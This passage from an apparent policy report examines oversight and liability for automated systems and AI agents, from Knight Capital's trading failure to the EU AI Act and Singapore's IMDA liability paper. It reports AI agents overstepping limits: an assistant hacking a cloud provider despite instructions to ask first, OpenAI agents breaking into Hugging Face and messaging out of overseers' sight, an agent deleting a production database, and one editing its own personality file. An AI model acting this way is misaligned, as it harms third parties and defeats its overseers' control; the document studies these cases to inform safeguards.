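| Knight paid a $12 million penalty | 2.6% of the loss |

A person approving these trades one at a time would have had little reason to refuse any of them, because a trade of 100 shares is unremarkable and the harm came from the number of trades. Knight's trading also changed the prices other investors got, some for the worse and some for the better. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

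From 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's own systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had nearly an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. It would be unfair to blame the recipients much, because nobody had made it their job to act on such emails.

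### What the SEC faulted

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or alert them when Knight exceeded it, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. That is too fast for any person to react, but an automatic block could have worked in time.

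If staff had disconnected SMARS after even five minutes, they would have prevented roughly eight-ninths of the trades, assuming the trades came at a steady rate. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers still contained Power Peg and now began running it too.

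The SEC accordingly faulted Knight for lacking adequate limits at the point where orders left SMARS, proper checks on new code and guidance for emergencies, not for failing to approve each trade. Knight had made all of these mistakes before the first bad trade. In the terms used for the office manager, it was responsible for how it delegated the trading, whether or not anyone saw the trades.

Hindsight may make the failure look easier to prevent than it was. The SEC says a "simple double-check" could have found the missed server, but some simple step would have prevented almost any accident, and a company cannot check everything twice. The missing limit is stronger evidence against Knight because a limit would have worked whatever caused the flood of orders, even if nobody had foreseen that a nine-year-old function would start running again.

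Knight had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices on a live market and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same error.

### The Market Access Rule

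Knight had broken the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size, or that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

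The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, but it remains responsible for the whole arrangement. It therefore cannot simply accept a customer's assurance that a trading program is safe. An equivalent rule for AI agents would put the limits somewhere the agent could not change them. MJ Rathbun's operator instead let the agent edit its own personality file.

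Every year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. In March 2012, five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the company had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had made much the same mistake when giving similar assurances in a report he received.

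Correct wording in the yearly certificate would not have stopped any of the trades. Signing it can mean as little as clicking "allow", particularly when the person signing relies on other people's signatures. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. When Knight first assessed its controls, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

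The certificate has one advantage over a permission prompt, which is that a chief executive can check what it covers, such as whether the firm has limits and whether anyone has tested them, and has a year to do so. But the SEC's order penalised only the company, so the defective certificate had no direct consequence for the man who signed it.

Such detailed rules are useful because a company may fail to take precautions even when its own money is at risk. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, so it had a strong financial reason to install the missing limit, but it had not done so. A company whose agent mainly puts other people's property at risk has less reason to be careful.

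### European limits and the required understanding

The European Union has more specific rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, set out in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. The regulation was written after the Knight events of 1 August, but applying its main requirements to them shows how it divides the work between machines and people.

| Requirement | Likely effect at Knight |
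|---|---|
| A person chosen by senior management authorises each new or substantially changed algorithm, and the firm records who made and approved each change | Someone would have had to answer for the update, though they might still have missed the eighth server |
| The firm blocks orders of unusual price, value or size, and limits the number of messages it sends | The size limits would have done little, because the trades were small, but a limit on messages could have stopped the flood |
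| An algorithm shuts down after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee restarts it | This could have stopped Power Peg early |
| Real-time alerts reach staff within five seconds | Power Peg would have made about 7,400 trades by then, but staff would have received an explicit warning, which their monitoring tool did not give them |
| The firm can immediately cancel any or all orders that exchanges have not yet carried out | Staff could have withdrawn waiting orders, but not reversed completed trades |
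| The firm reviews its algorithms and controls every year, and tests them at twice the highest volume of the previous six months | A serious review could have found that nothing automatically limited SMARS |

The automatic limits act first because they work without anyone watching. People set those limits, respond to alerts and decide whether to restart. The firm must assign monitoring to both the trader in charge and a risk control function that does not report to them, so that the person with the most to gain from continuing to trade is not the only one watching.

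The Regulation also requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, to have "at least a general understanding" of how its trading systems and algorithms operate. They must be "in continuous contact with persons within the firm who have detailed technical knowledge". They must also be able, at all times, to cancel the firm's orders themselves or contact someone who can.

The Regulation does not define "general understanding", but the Knight case suggests a reasonable interpretation. A compliance officer there would have needed to know that SMARS turns one order into many, that it should stop when the customer's order is complete, and what would stop it if it didn't. They would not have needed to read the code. Asking the engineers about the last point could have revealed that nothing would stop SMARS.

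This standard seems less demanding for any single person than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand both the system and their own accountability for it. Under the Regulation, an engineer may know the details while a compliance officer knows the rules, provided they talk to each other. The compliance officer must still know enough to ask useful questions, and the firm must give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge the people running the algorithms. Some staff at OpenAI had seen its agents' message board, but leaders did not appreciate its significance. A duty of continuous contact is meant to prevent this, although people in regular contact can still fail to mention an important fact.

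The standard is harder to apply to AI agents. Knight's engineers could in principle have read Power Peg's code and worked out what it would do. Nobody can read a language model and predict its steps that way, and the people who know most about the model usually work for its developer. Under the Regulation, a firm that buys software remains fully responsible for meeting the rules and must have "sufficient knowledge" and documentation to do so. For an agent, sufficient knowledge could reasonably mean knowing its tools, what it can access, its test results and how to stop it, without being able to explain each choice it makes.

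Small companies would still struggle. The Regulation lets firms adjust many of their arrangements to their size and complexity, but its rules depend on firms having compliance staff and technical experts. A two-person business that buys an agent may have neither, and its only way to reach someone who understands the agent in detail may be a supplier's support desk.

### Britain's senior managers

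British financial law also makes individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank or other regulated firm has defined responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. Managers can therefore be responsible for a machine's decision that they never saw, but only if they failed to take those steps.

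In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial regulators, raised the question of how much senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach and urged the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of financial firms, to publish guidance on the question by the end of 2026.

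The FCA agreed in March to publish examples of good and poor practice, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) recounts. It published them on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), with 20 short case studies. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA advises senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their areas, and to seek information and expertise where they need it. It also advises that human oversight should be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks or challenge decisions.

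The FCA met the committee's deadline, but this advice only partly answers the committee's question. Managers already had a duty to take reasonable steps, so telling them to take reasonable steps to understand a risk adds little. The standard arguably should stay flexible, because a manager whose staff use AI to transcribe meetings needs to know much less than one whose AI agents move customers' money. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the regulator will demand more as firms give AI systems more autonomy. But a flexible standard gives limited help to a manager who wants to know, before approving an agent, whether they understand enough.

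The FCA does not plan new rules for AI. The Mills Review, which it commissioned to examine AI's effects on retail finance, reported in July 2026 that the existing framework remained suitable. According to Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review expressed more confidence about cases where a person remains in control than about cases where people merely approve what a system proposes. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports that distinction.

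British firms may not have tested the regime much on unseen decisions. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents. These firms mostly used agents to support decisions that people made and carried out, though the sample does not represent the whole industry. The FCA is preparing for agents that act for customers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes the FCA's plan for a framework covering an agent's identity, its authority and who is accountable for it.

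The FCA also says that firms must report significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could be more useful than another certificate. Knight's loss in 2011 and OpenAI's alert in June 2026 were warnings that an outsider might have taken more seriously than the company did.

### Numerical limits for an office agent

Suppose the office manager's company sets the four limits below, which are like a broker's, and a system outside the agent's control enforces them.

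| Limit | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of £50 per purchase and £200 a day | Repeated or unusually large purchases | An email accepting a three-year contract on which no payment is due that day |
| 20 messages a day to people outside the company | A mass mailing | One message with the payroll file attached |
| 100 deleted files per job | The loss of an entire shared drive | A folder of 12 signed contracts |
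| One hour of running time, after which a person must restart it | An agent left running overnight | The whole 40-minute tidying job |

These limits would be useful. If a fault made the agent send customers the same reminder every second, it would have to stop after 20 messages instead of sending 3,600 in an hour. This would be a smaller version of Knight's failure, in which each act did little harm but a large number of them did a great deal.

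The contracts are different because the agent needed only one deletion to lose them. If the company lowered the limit to ten files, the agent would still delete ten of the 12 contracts before it stopped. A job to delete 120 real duplicates would also stop 11 times before finishing. By the eleventh restart, the manager might be paying as little attention as the testers who had answered 50 permission prompts.

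Numerical limits suit trading because the size of a position is a fair measure of how much a firm could lose. Most of what an agent does has no comparable measure. A two-line email can do more damage than 500 routine ones, and Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was a single post.

The company must also decide what its limits should count. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one command in nine seconds, so limits on commands or running time would not have stopped it. A limit on the number of records deleted might have, but only if Railway, which ran the storage, had checked what the command would delete before carrying it out.

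Limits on each agent can also miss what many agents do together. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over seven days, an average of about eight a day each. A limit of 20 a day per agent would not have stopped the average agent. A limit on the group's total, like the firm-wide limit the Market Access Rule requires, could have stopped the exchange, but only if it had covered a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned for.

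An order can be within every numerical limit and still be part of an attempt to manipulate the market, because manipulation depends on the order's purpose and the trader's other orders. The European Regulation therefore requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation, with alerts by the next trading day in most cases, and to have people assess what it finds. A firm can investigate a suspicious trade the next day and may be able to compensate those it harmed, but a next-day alert would come too late to save contracts that had been permanently deleted.

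A better set of limits for an office agent would depend on the kind of action. The company could allow no permanent deletions, accepted contracts or messages containing payroll data without a person's approval, and set higher limits for everything else. The manager would then receive a few requests that deserved her attention. This would have protected the contracts, provided the limit on deletions also covered other ways of losing a file, such as overwriting it. The company would have to think of those ways in advance, whereas a broker that limits the value of its orders doesn't need a similar list.

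It would also need an emergency stop. Closing the window may not be enough if the agent has scheduled tasks or queued messages, so the stop should cancel those and withdraw the agent's access to the company's systems. The European Regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. An office has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an agent stopped halfway through moving a folder may leave the files split between two places. Somebody should therefore test the stop before relying on it, and a colleague should be able to use it when the manager is away.

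## The EU AI Act's duty to appoint a competent overseer

The EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will soon require high-risk AI systems to have a working way to stop them and a competent person to oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing, border control, critical infrastructure and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

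The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The provider may be the developer of the underlying model or a smaller company that builds a product on that model. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, as the office manager's company did. The overseer is a person the deployer chooses to watch the system.

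The Act would not have required a competent overseer for most of the agents discussed so far. Neither tidying shared files nor PocketOS's programming work is a high-risk use. MJ Rathbun's operator probably had no duties as a deployer, because the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Act also excludes most testing before a system reaches the market, so it might not have covered OpenAI's test either.

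### What Articles 4, 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations
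- monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The Act's wording on automation bias covers only awareness, and an overseer can be aware of the tendency to trust a machine and still give in to it. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

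Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator.

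Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems generally, so it is the only one of these three articles that would bind the office manager's company. The EU weakened it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Before that, companies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any individual's level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes this as a pragmatic adjustment that keeps the duty mandatory.

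The change is smaller than it looks, since the old version already required only a company's best efforts. It also does not alter Article 26, so an overseer of a high-risk system must still be competent. The change matters more for ordinary agents, because the office manager's company could comply by offering her suitable training, even if she still believed afterwards that deleted files go to a recycle bin.

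The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. It took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Before 2 December 2027, Article 26 does not oblige any employer to appoint an overseer.

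### An agent that screens 200 job applicants

Suppose a hotel chain receives 200 applications for jobs in its reservations office. For each applicant, the chain's AI agent runs two searches, sends a follow-up question and gives a score. The agent completes these 800 steps in 40 minutes, or one every three seconds. It then ranks the applicants, shortlists the top 20 for interview and drafts rejections for the other 180. The chain appoints one of its recruiters as overseer.

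Spending a minute on each step would take her more than 13 hours. Three minutes on each applicant would take ten hours, about as long as reading the applications without an agent. Ten minutes on each of 20 applicants chosen at random would take three hours and twenty minutes. The table shows which Article 14 abilities she could realistically use at each level.

| Ability | For each step | For each applicant | For the system as a whole |
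|---|---|---|---|
| Understand capacities and limits | No, because nobody can fully explain why the model chose one search over another | Partly, if she knows which kinds of application it handles badly | Yes, from the provider's instructions and test results |
| Notice anomalies | Only with automatic alerts | Yes, for the applications she opens | Yes, by comparing results across groups |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Not realistically, over 800 steps | For a sample, by scoring applicants before she sees the agent's score | Yes, through training and planted errors |
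| Interpret the output | Yes, but one search result explains little | Yes, if she knows what the score measures | Yes, if she knows how reliable the ranking is |
| Override or reverse it | No, because she cannot recall a message once it is sent | Yes, if rejections wait for her approval | Yes, by discarding the ranking |
| Stop it | Only by luck, in three seconds | Only for applicants the agent has not reached | Yes |

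She can learn most of what she needs to know before the agent starts. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Such knowledge resembles the "general understanding" that European trading rules require of compliance staff. For example, she might learn that the agent confuses people who share a name, and then check every applicant with a common name.

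Some anomalies can't be seen in any single application. Suppose 50 of the 200 applicants have taken a career break, and the agent shortlists only one of them. At the rate for everyone else, it would have shortlisted about five. Each of the 49 rejections might look reasonable on its own, so the recruiter could read them all carefully and miss a pattern that a simple count would reveal in minutes. The count would not prove that the agent was unfair, because the groups might differ in other ways, but it would be a good reason to hold the rejections and investigate. If the agent had discriminated unlawfully, this could be a "serious incident" under the Act, which the chain would have to report immediately.

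The recruiter also needs to see some of the applicants the agent rejected. If it shows her only the shortlist, she can remove a weak candidate but can't find a strong one among the 180 it rejected. Reviewing a random sample of those 180 would therefore be more useful than reviewing the top 20 again.

She could also misread a score. If the agent gives an applicant 72 because it found evidence for 72% of the listed requirements, she might think the applicant has a 72% chance of doing the job well. She could then reject someone who had the right experience but described it in unusual words.

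She can override individual results only if the chain designs the process to allow it. If the agent sends rejections as soon as it finishes, a good applicant may accept another job before she intervenes. Holding the emails for two days would give her time to reverse the agent's decisions. The stop button needs similar planning, because if she presses it after 20 minutes, only half the applicants will have scores. In a safe state, nobody would receive a rejection based on the unfinished ranking.

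Article 14 does not require a person to confirm every result of a hiring agent. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, it requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Lawmakers could therefore have required a check on each hiring result but chose not to. The hotel chain can comply without anyone watching all 800 steps, but it needs to show that its recruiter could notice and correct the mistakes that matter.

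### When a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk

Many employers will use a general-purpose agent for hiring, one that can also book travel or write code. Whether such an agent is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring is not enough to exclude it if the advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

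A deployer can also become the provider under Article 25 if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs. That organisation must take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation, an assessment that the system meets the rules, and registration in an EU database.

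| What happens | Is the agent high-risk? | Who is the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells the hotel chain an agent for screening applicants | Yes | The supplier |
| A supplier markets an agent for any office task and does not clearly exclude hiring | Probably, under the draft guidelines | The supplier |
| A supplier clearly excludes hiring everywhere, but the chain uses the agent to rank applicants | Yes, once the chain changes its purpose | The chain, which is also the deployer |
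| The chain uses the agent only to book interview rooms | Probably not | The supplier, but without high-risk duties |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives a simpler account, in which the user of a multi-purpose tool decides what the tool is for and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. This account fits a supplier that has clearly excluded hiring as a use, but it is less convincing for one that has advertised its agent for every purpose, because the draft guidelines would hold that supplier to its marketing.

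When the hotel chain does become the provider, it has to make the agent fit for oversight even though another company built it. The original supplier must normally help by sharing documentation and known weaknesses, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. In that case, the law makes the chain responsible without giving it the knowledge it needs. This is still defensible, because the chain chose to use the agent for a purpose its supplier had ruled out. Most small employers would be wise to buy a product meant for hiring or keep the agent away from applicants.

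An AI tool that materially influences an employment decision can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, according to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). An employer cannot avoid the rules by splitting the work between one agent that searches, another that sends messages and a third that ranks, because the guidelines treat agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose as a single system (Mondaq, *EU AI Act*). The law firm Freshfields describes a narrow exception for parts that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Booking interview rooms would probably qualify, but searching for information that affects an applicant's score would not.

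The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, so some of these answers may change.

### Whether people can do what the law assumes

Critics argue that laws like this rely on abilities people don't have. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) objects that European and British law takes too little account of the different ways a person can be involved in a computer's decision. The paper treats the person as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program consults at certain points. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change the result in some way other than by stopping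 the program.

Their three main arrangements can be applied to the hotel chain:

- In trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. The recruiter can accept the agent's shortlist or abandon it, but cannot change it.
- In endpoint action, there is one real query, at the end. The agent offers 40 candidates and she chooses 20 of them.
- In involved interaction, there are several real queries, with no number fixed in advance. The agent asks her how to treat a career break or a foreign qualification, and uses her answers as it continues.

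A company could describe all three as having a human in the loop, although the recruiter has much more control in some than in others. Article 14 partly distinguishes between them, because it lists the ability to override or reverse a result, which a stop button alone would not give her. But the article does not specify how often she must use the abilities it lists, or at what point in the process.

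Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person has more chances to catch problems and contribute their own judgement. It also makes the process harder to predict and explain. One yes-or-no question creates two possible paths through the process, and ten create up to 1,024. They conclude that explaining a system technically and attributing legal responsibility for it involve an unavoidable trade-off.

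Tiredness would be a more immediate problem for the recruiter. If the agent asked her two questions about each applicant, she would have to answer 400. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were already refusing fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Recruiters may judge applications better than those testers judged commands, but an unfair ranking is much harder to spot than a dangerous command. Nobody has been able to measure how overseers appointed under the high-risk duties perform, because those duties do not apply yet.

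A human overseer might even make matters worse. Chiodo and colleagues cite research by Sele and Chugunova, which suggests that including a person makes people more willing to use an AI system but may make its decisions less accurate. They also cite a review by Ben Green, who argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms generally fail to fix the algorithms' flaws. He thinks these policies also make the algorithms look legitimate and help the agencies and suppliers behind them avoid responsibility for the results. If the hotel chain's agent was unfair to people with career breaks, the chain could blame the recruiter who approved its shortlist. Chiodo and colleagues call this "scapegoating", and stress that many failures are outside the overseer's control.

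The Act places these duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to give the overseer training, authority and support. When providers reduce risks, they must also consider how much knowledge and experience they can expect of the deployer. If the hotel chain gave its recruiter 20 minutes to review 200 applicants, it would struggle to argue that she had the necessary support, and her failure to spot the pattern would be evidence against the chain.

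This reply is sound as a reading of the law, but the practical danger remains. An employer can discipline a recruiter long before a regulator asks how much time she had. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company might produce a job title, a training certificate and a stop button without finding out whether its oversight works.

The hotel chain could find out by adding ten invented applications with obviously wrong scores and counting how many the recruiter corrects. If she corrects nine, the chain has some reason to rely on her. If she corrects only two despite having plenty of time, it should change the arrangement, perhaps by having her score applicants before she sees the agent's ranking.

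### Singapore's voluntary approach

Singapore has not made oversight of agents a legal duty in the same way. Its 2026 governance framework for agentic AI is voluntary and refers to meaningful human accountability, while a separate paper covers liability. A scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 also led to a related set of recommendations. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, one of which is human oversight. The principles draw on practice at leading AI companies and on governance frameworks from several countries.

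Several of the others would reduce how much the hotel chain's recruiter has to catch. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent could read the 200 applications but not the chain's personnel files, and it could not send rejections. Validated deployment would mean testing it on past applications before it handled real ones, and auditability would mean keeping records that someone could check afterwards. Interruptibility (whether people can stop an agent) and legibility (whether they can follow what it is doing) closely resemble abilities on Article 14's list.

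These principles suit agents better than the Act in one respect. The Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is for, so it requires an overseer for a hiring agent with very limited access but usually not for a coding agent that can delete a company's live database. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and at PocketOS that access mattered more than the purpose of the task.

Bengio and colleagues also write that no single actor can make agents safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes a similar point about agents that deal with other organisations' agents. If some applicants used their own agents to answer the hotel chain's questions, the recruiter could inspect her side of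 the exchange but could not control theirs.

Companies can ignore a voluntary framework. Bengio and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. The hotel chain could limit its agent's access and test its recruiter today, well before December 2027. If it did neither, a regulator would have no power under a voluntary framework to compel it.

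## Liability for a decision nobody saw

The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework mostly cover what companies should do before an agent causes harm. Liability law determines who pays afterwards, and it can hold people liable who did not know what the agent was doing. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), works through a hypothetical case of this kind. IMDA based the paper on meetings of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper covers claims for compensation, not criminal law.

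### The midnight class

Alice uses a personal assistant agent that Company Y built on another company's model. She has let it read a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

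At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance and the agent can't open the document, so it breaks into Z's servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people then suffer identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it rated the break-in as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

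Z and the people whose data leaked want compensation. Their most likely claim is negligence. They would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a type of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

The first obstacle to liability is the duty of care, which under Singapore law requires both foreseeable harm and a close enough relationship between the parties. Y had no particular connection with the identity theft victims, and the developer of the model had even less. If they owed a duty to these strangers, they might owe one to the whole world. The working group's best counter-argument is that such companies build products for huge numbers of people and routinely have to fix security flaws in them. Some members added that the more control a company has over an agent, the more it should consider possible victims.

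To decide who fell short, the group first considers what each party controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal actions, and told its customers how often the model failed to do so. Y could have tested the finished agent for the same faults and given users a way to approve its actions.

Alice is harder to fault. The group suggests comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user", and she had already given the agent a sensible instruction. She could in theory have stayed up to watch it, but few people would use an assistant that needed watching at midnight. Her instruction failed because the agent treated her silence as a reason to go ahead. Y was in a better position to build in the opposite rule, that the agent should not act without an answer, although on this occasion she would have missed out on a place in a class under that rule.

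The case has no separate deployer. The group briefly considered calling Alice one, since she set the agent's goals and limits, but kept her as an ordinary user. If her employer had supplied the agent for work, the employer would have chosen its permissions, its tasks and how it was supervised. A court could then reasonably expect more of the employer than of Alice, such as testing what the agent does when a service is unavailable and nobody answers its questions.

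### Foreseeing the harm and proving its cause

Courts generally ask whether a defendant should have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it came about, so an operator may be liable even if nobody could have predicted the midnight break-in. In the paper's example, a company's trading agent loses other people's money by stealing from their accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose money.

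By this test, the office manager's loss of files was easy to foresee, but hacking is an extreme step for an assistant that books classes. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so even unexpected behavior is foreseeable. This argument goes too far because it would make every harm foreseeable. The paper accepts that foreseeability remains a problem unless somebody can define the type of harm.

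Two months after IMDA published the paper, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in supports a better argument, that a developer can no longer plausibly say it never imagined an agent hacking a server to finish its task. Alice might still plausibly say so, since people who use an assistant to book classes don't necessarily follow AI security news.

Z and the other victims would also have to prove whose failure caused the break-in. If the agent's written reasoning is accurate, it noticed Alice's instruction and overrode it, so a more carefully worded instruction would probably have made no difference. That helps Alice, but researchers have found that such reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts. The other possible causes are the model's training and Y's design, and the developer and Y hold the relevant data, code and logs. Some members thought it nearly impossible for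 a victim to pinpoint what had gone wrong. Others thought this no harder than other technical disputes, which courts have learned to handle.

Most of the group believed existing law could deal with many cases. But the group also accepted that Alice, Y and the developer might all have taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail, and the loss would stay with people who had only chosen where to store their documents.

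### What the law can require a deployer to have known

Negligence is one of several standards a law can use. The table applies the main ones to a company whose agent breaks into a supplier's server overnight. Exact definitions vary by country and offence.

| Standard | When the company is liable | What it would have to have understood about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the break-in | That the agent was able to break in and would act on its wishes |
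| Knowledge | It was aware of the break-in, or practically certain it would happen | What the agent was doing, or was bound to do |
| Recklessness | It was aware of a serious risk and took it without good reason | That the agent might break into other people's systems, though not which ones or when |
| Negligence | A reasonable company would have noticed the risk and guarded against it | Nothing, provided it ought to have found out |
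| Strict liability | The agent caused a harm that the rule covers | Nothing |

A company that doesn't watch its agent will rarely be liable under the first two standards. It can still be reckless if it accepted a serious risk when it started the agent. But recklessness depends on what the company actually realised, so a firm that lists its agent's passwords, finds a dangerous one and leaves it in place is easier to convict than one that never looked. Under a negligence standard, failing to look can itself be the fault, so ignorance protects a company much less.

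Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when a program acts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case that the IMDA paper discusses, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange let a trader's program sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades on the ground that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the trader's programmer had known when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an obvious error.

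The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, because the program's behaviour is settled when it is written. The approach suits agents badly, because a court looking for a guilty mind at the time of writing would almost always find none. Nobody at the developer had thought about Alice's class, for example. The dissenting judge's question still works for an agent, though the paper warns that it would make business deals less certain.

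### "The AI did it" as a defence

The best-known attempt to blame the software itself is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Its defence was that the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and had to answer for what it told customers. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that the tribunal described this as "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the airline's website.

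Nobody at Air Canada saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did, but this did not excuse the airline. It had a duty to take reasonable care that its website was accurate, and it could have tested the chatbot's answers against its own refund policy. However, Moffatt was a customer, which is a much closer relationship than the one between Company Y and the strangers whose documents leaked, so the case helps those strangers less than headlines about it suggest. It was also a small-claims decision about one wrong answer, not about an agent that had taken action.

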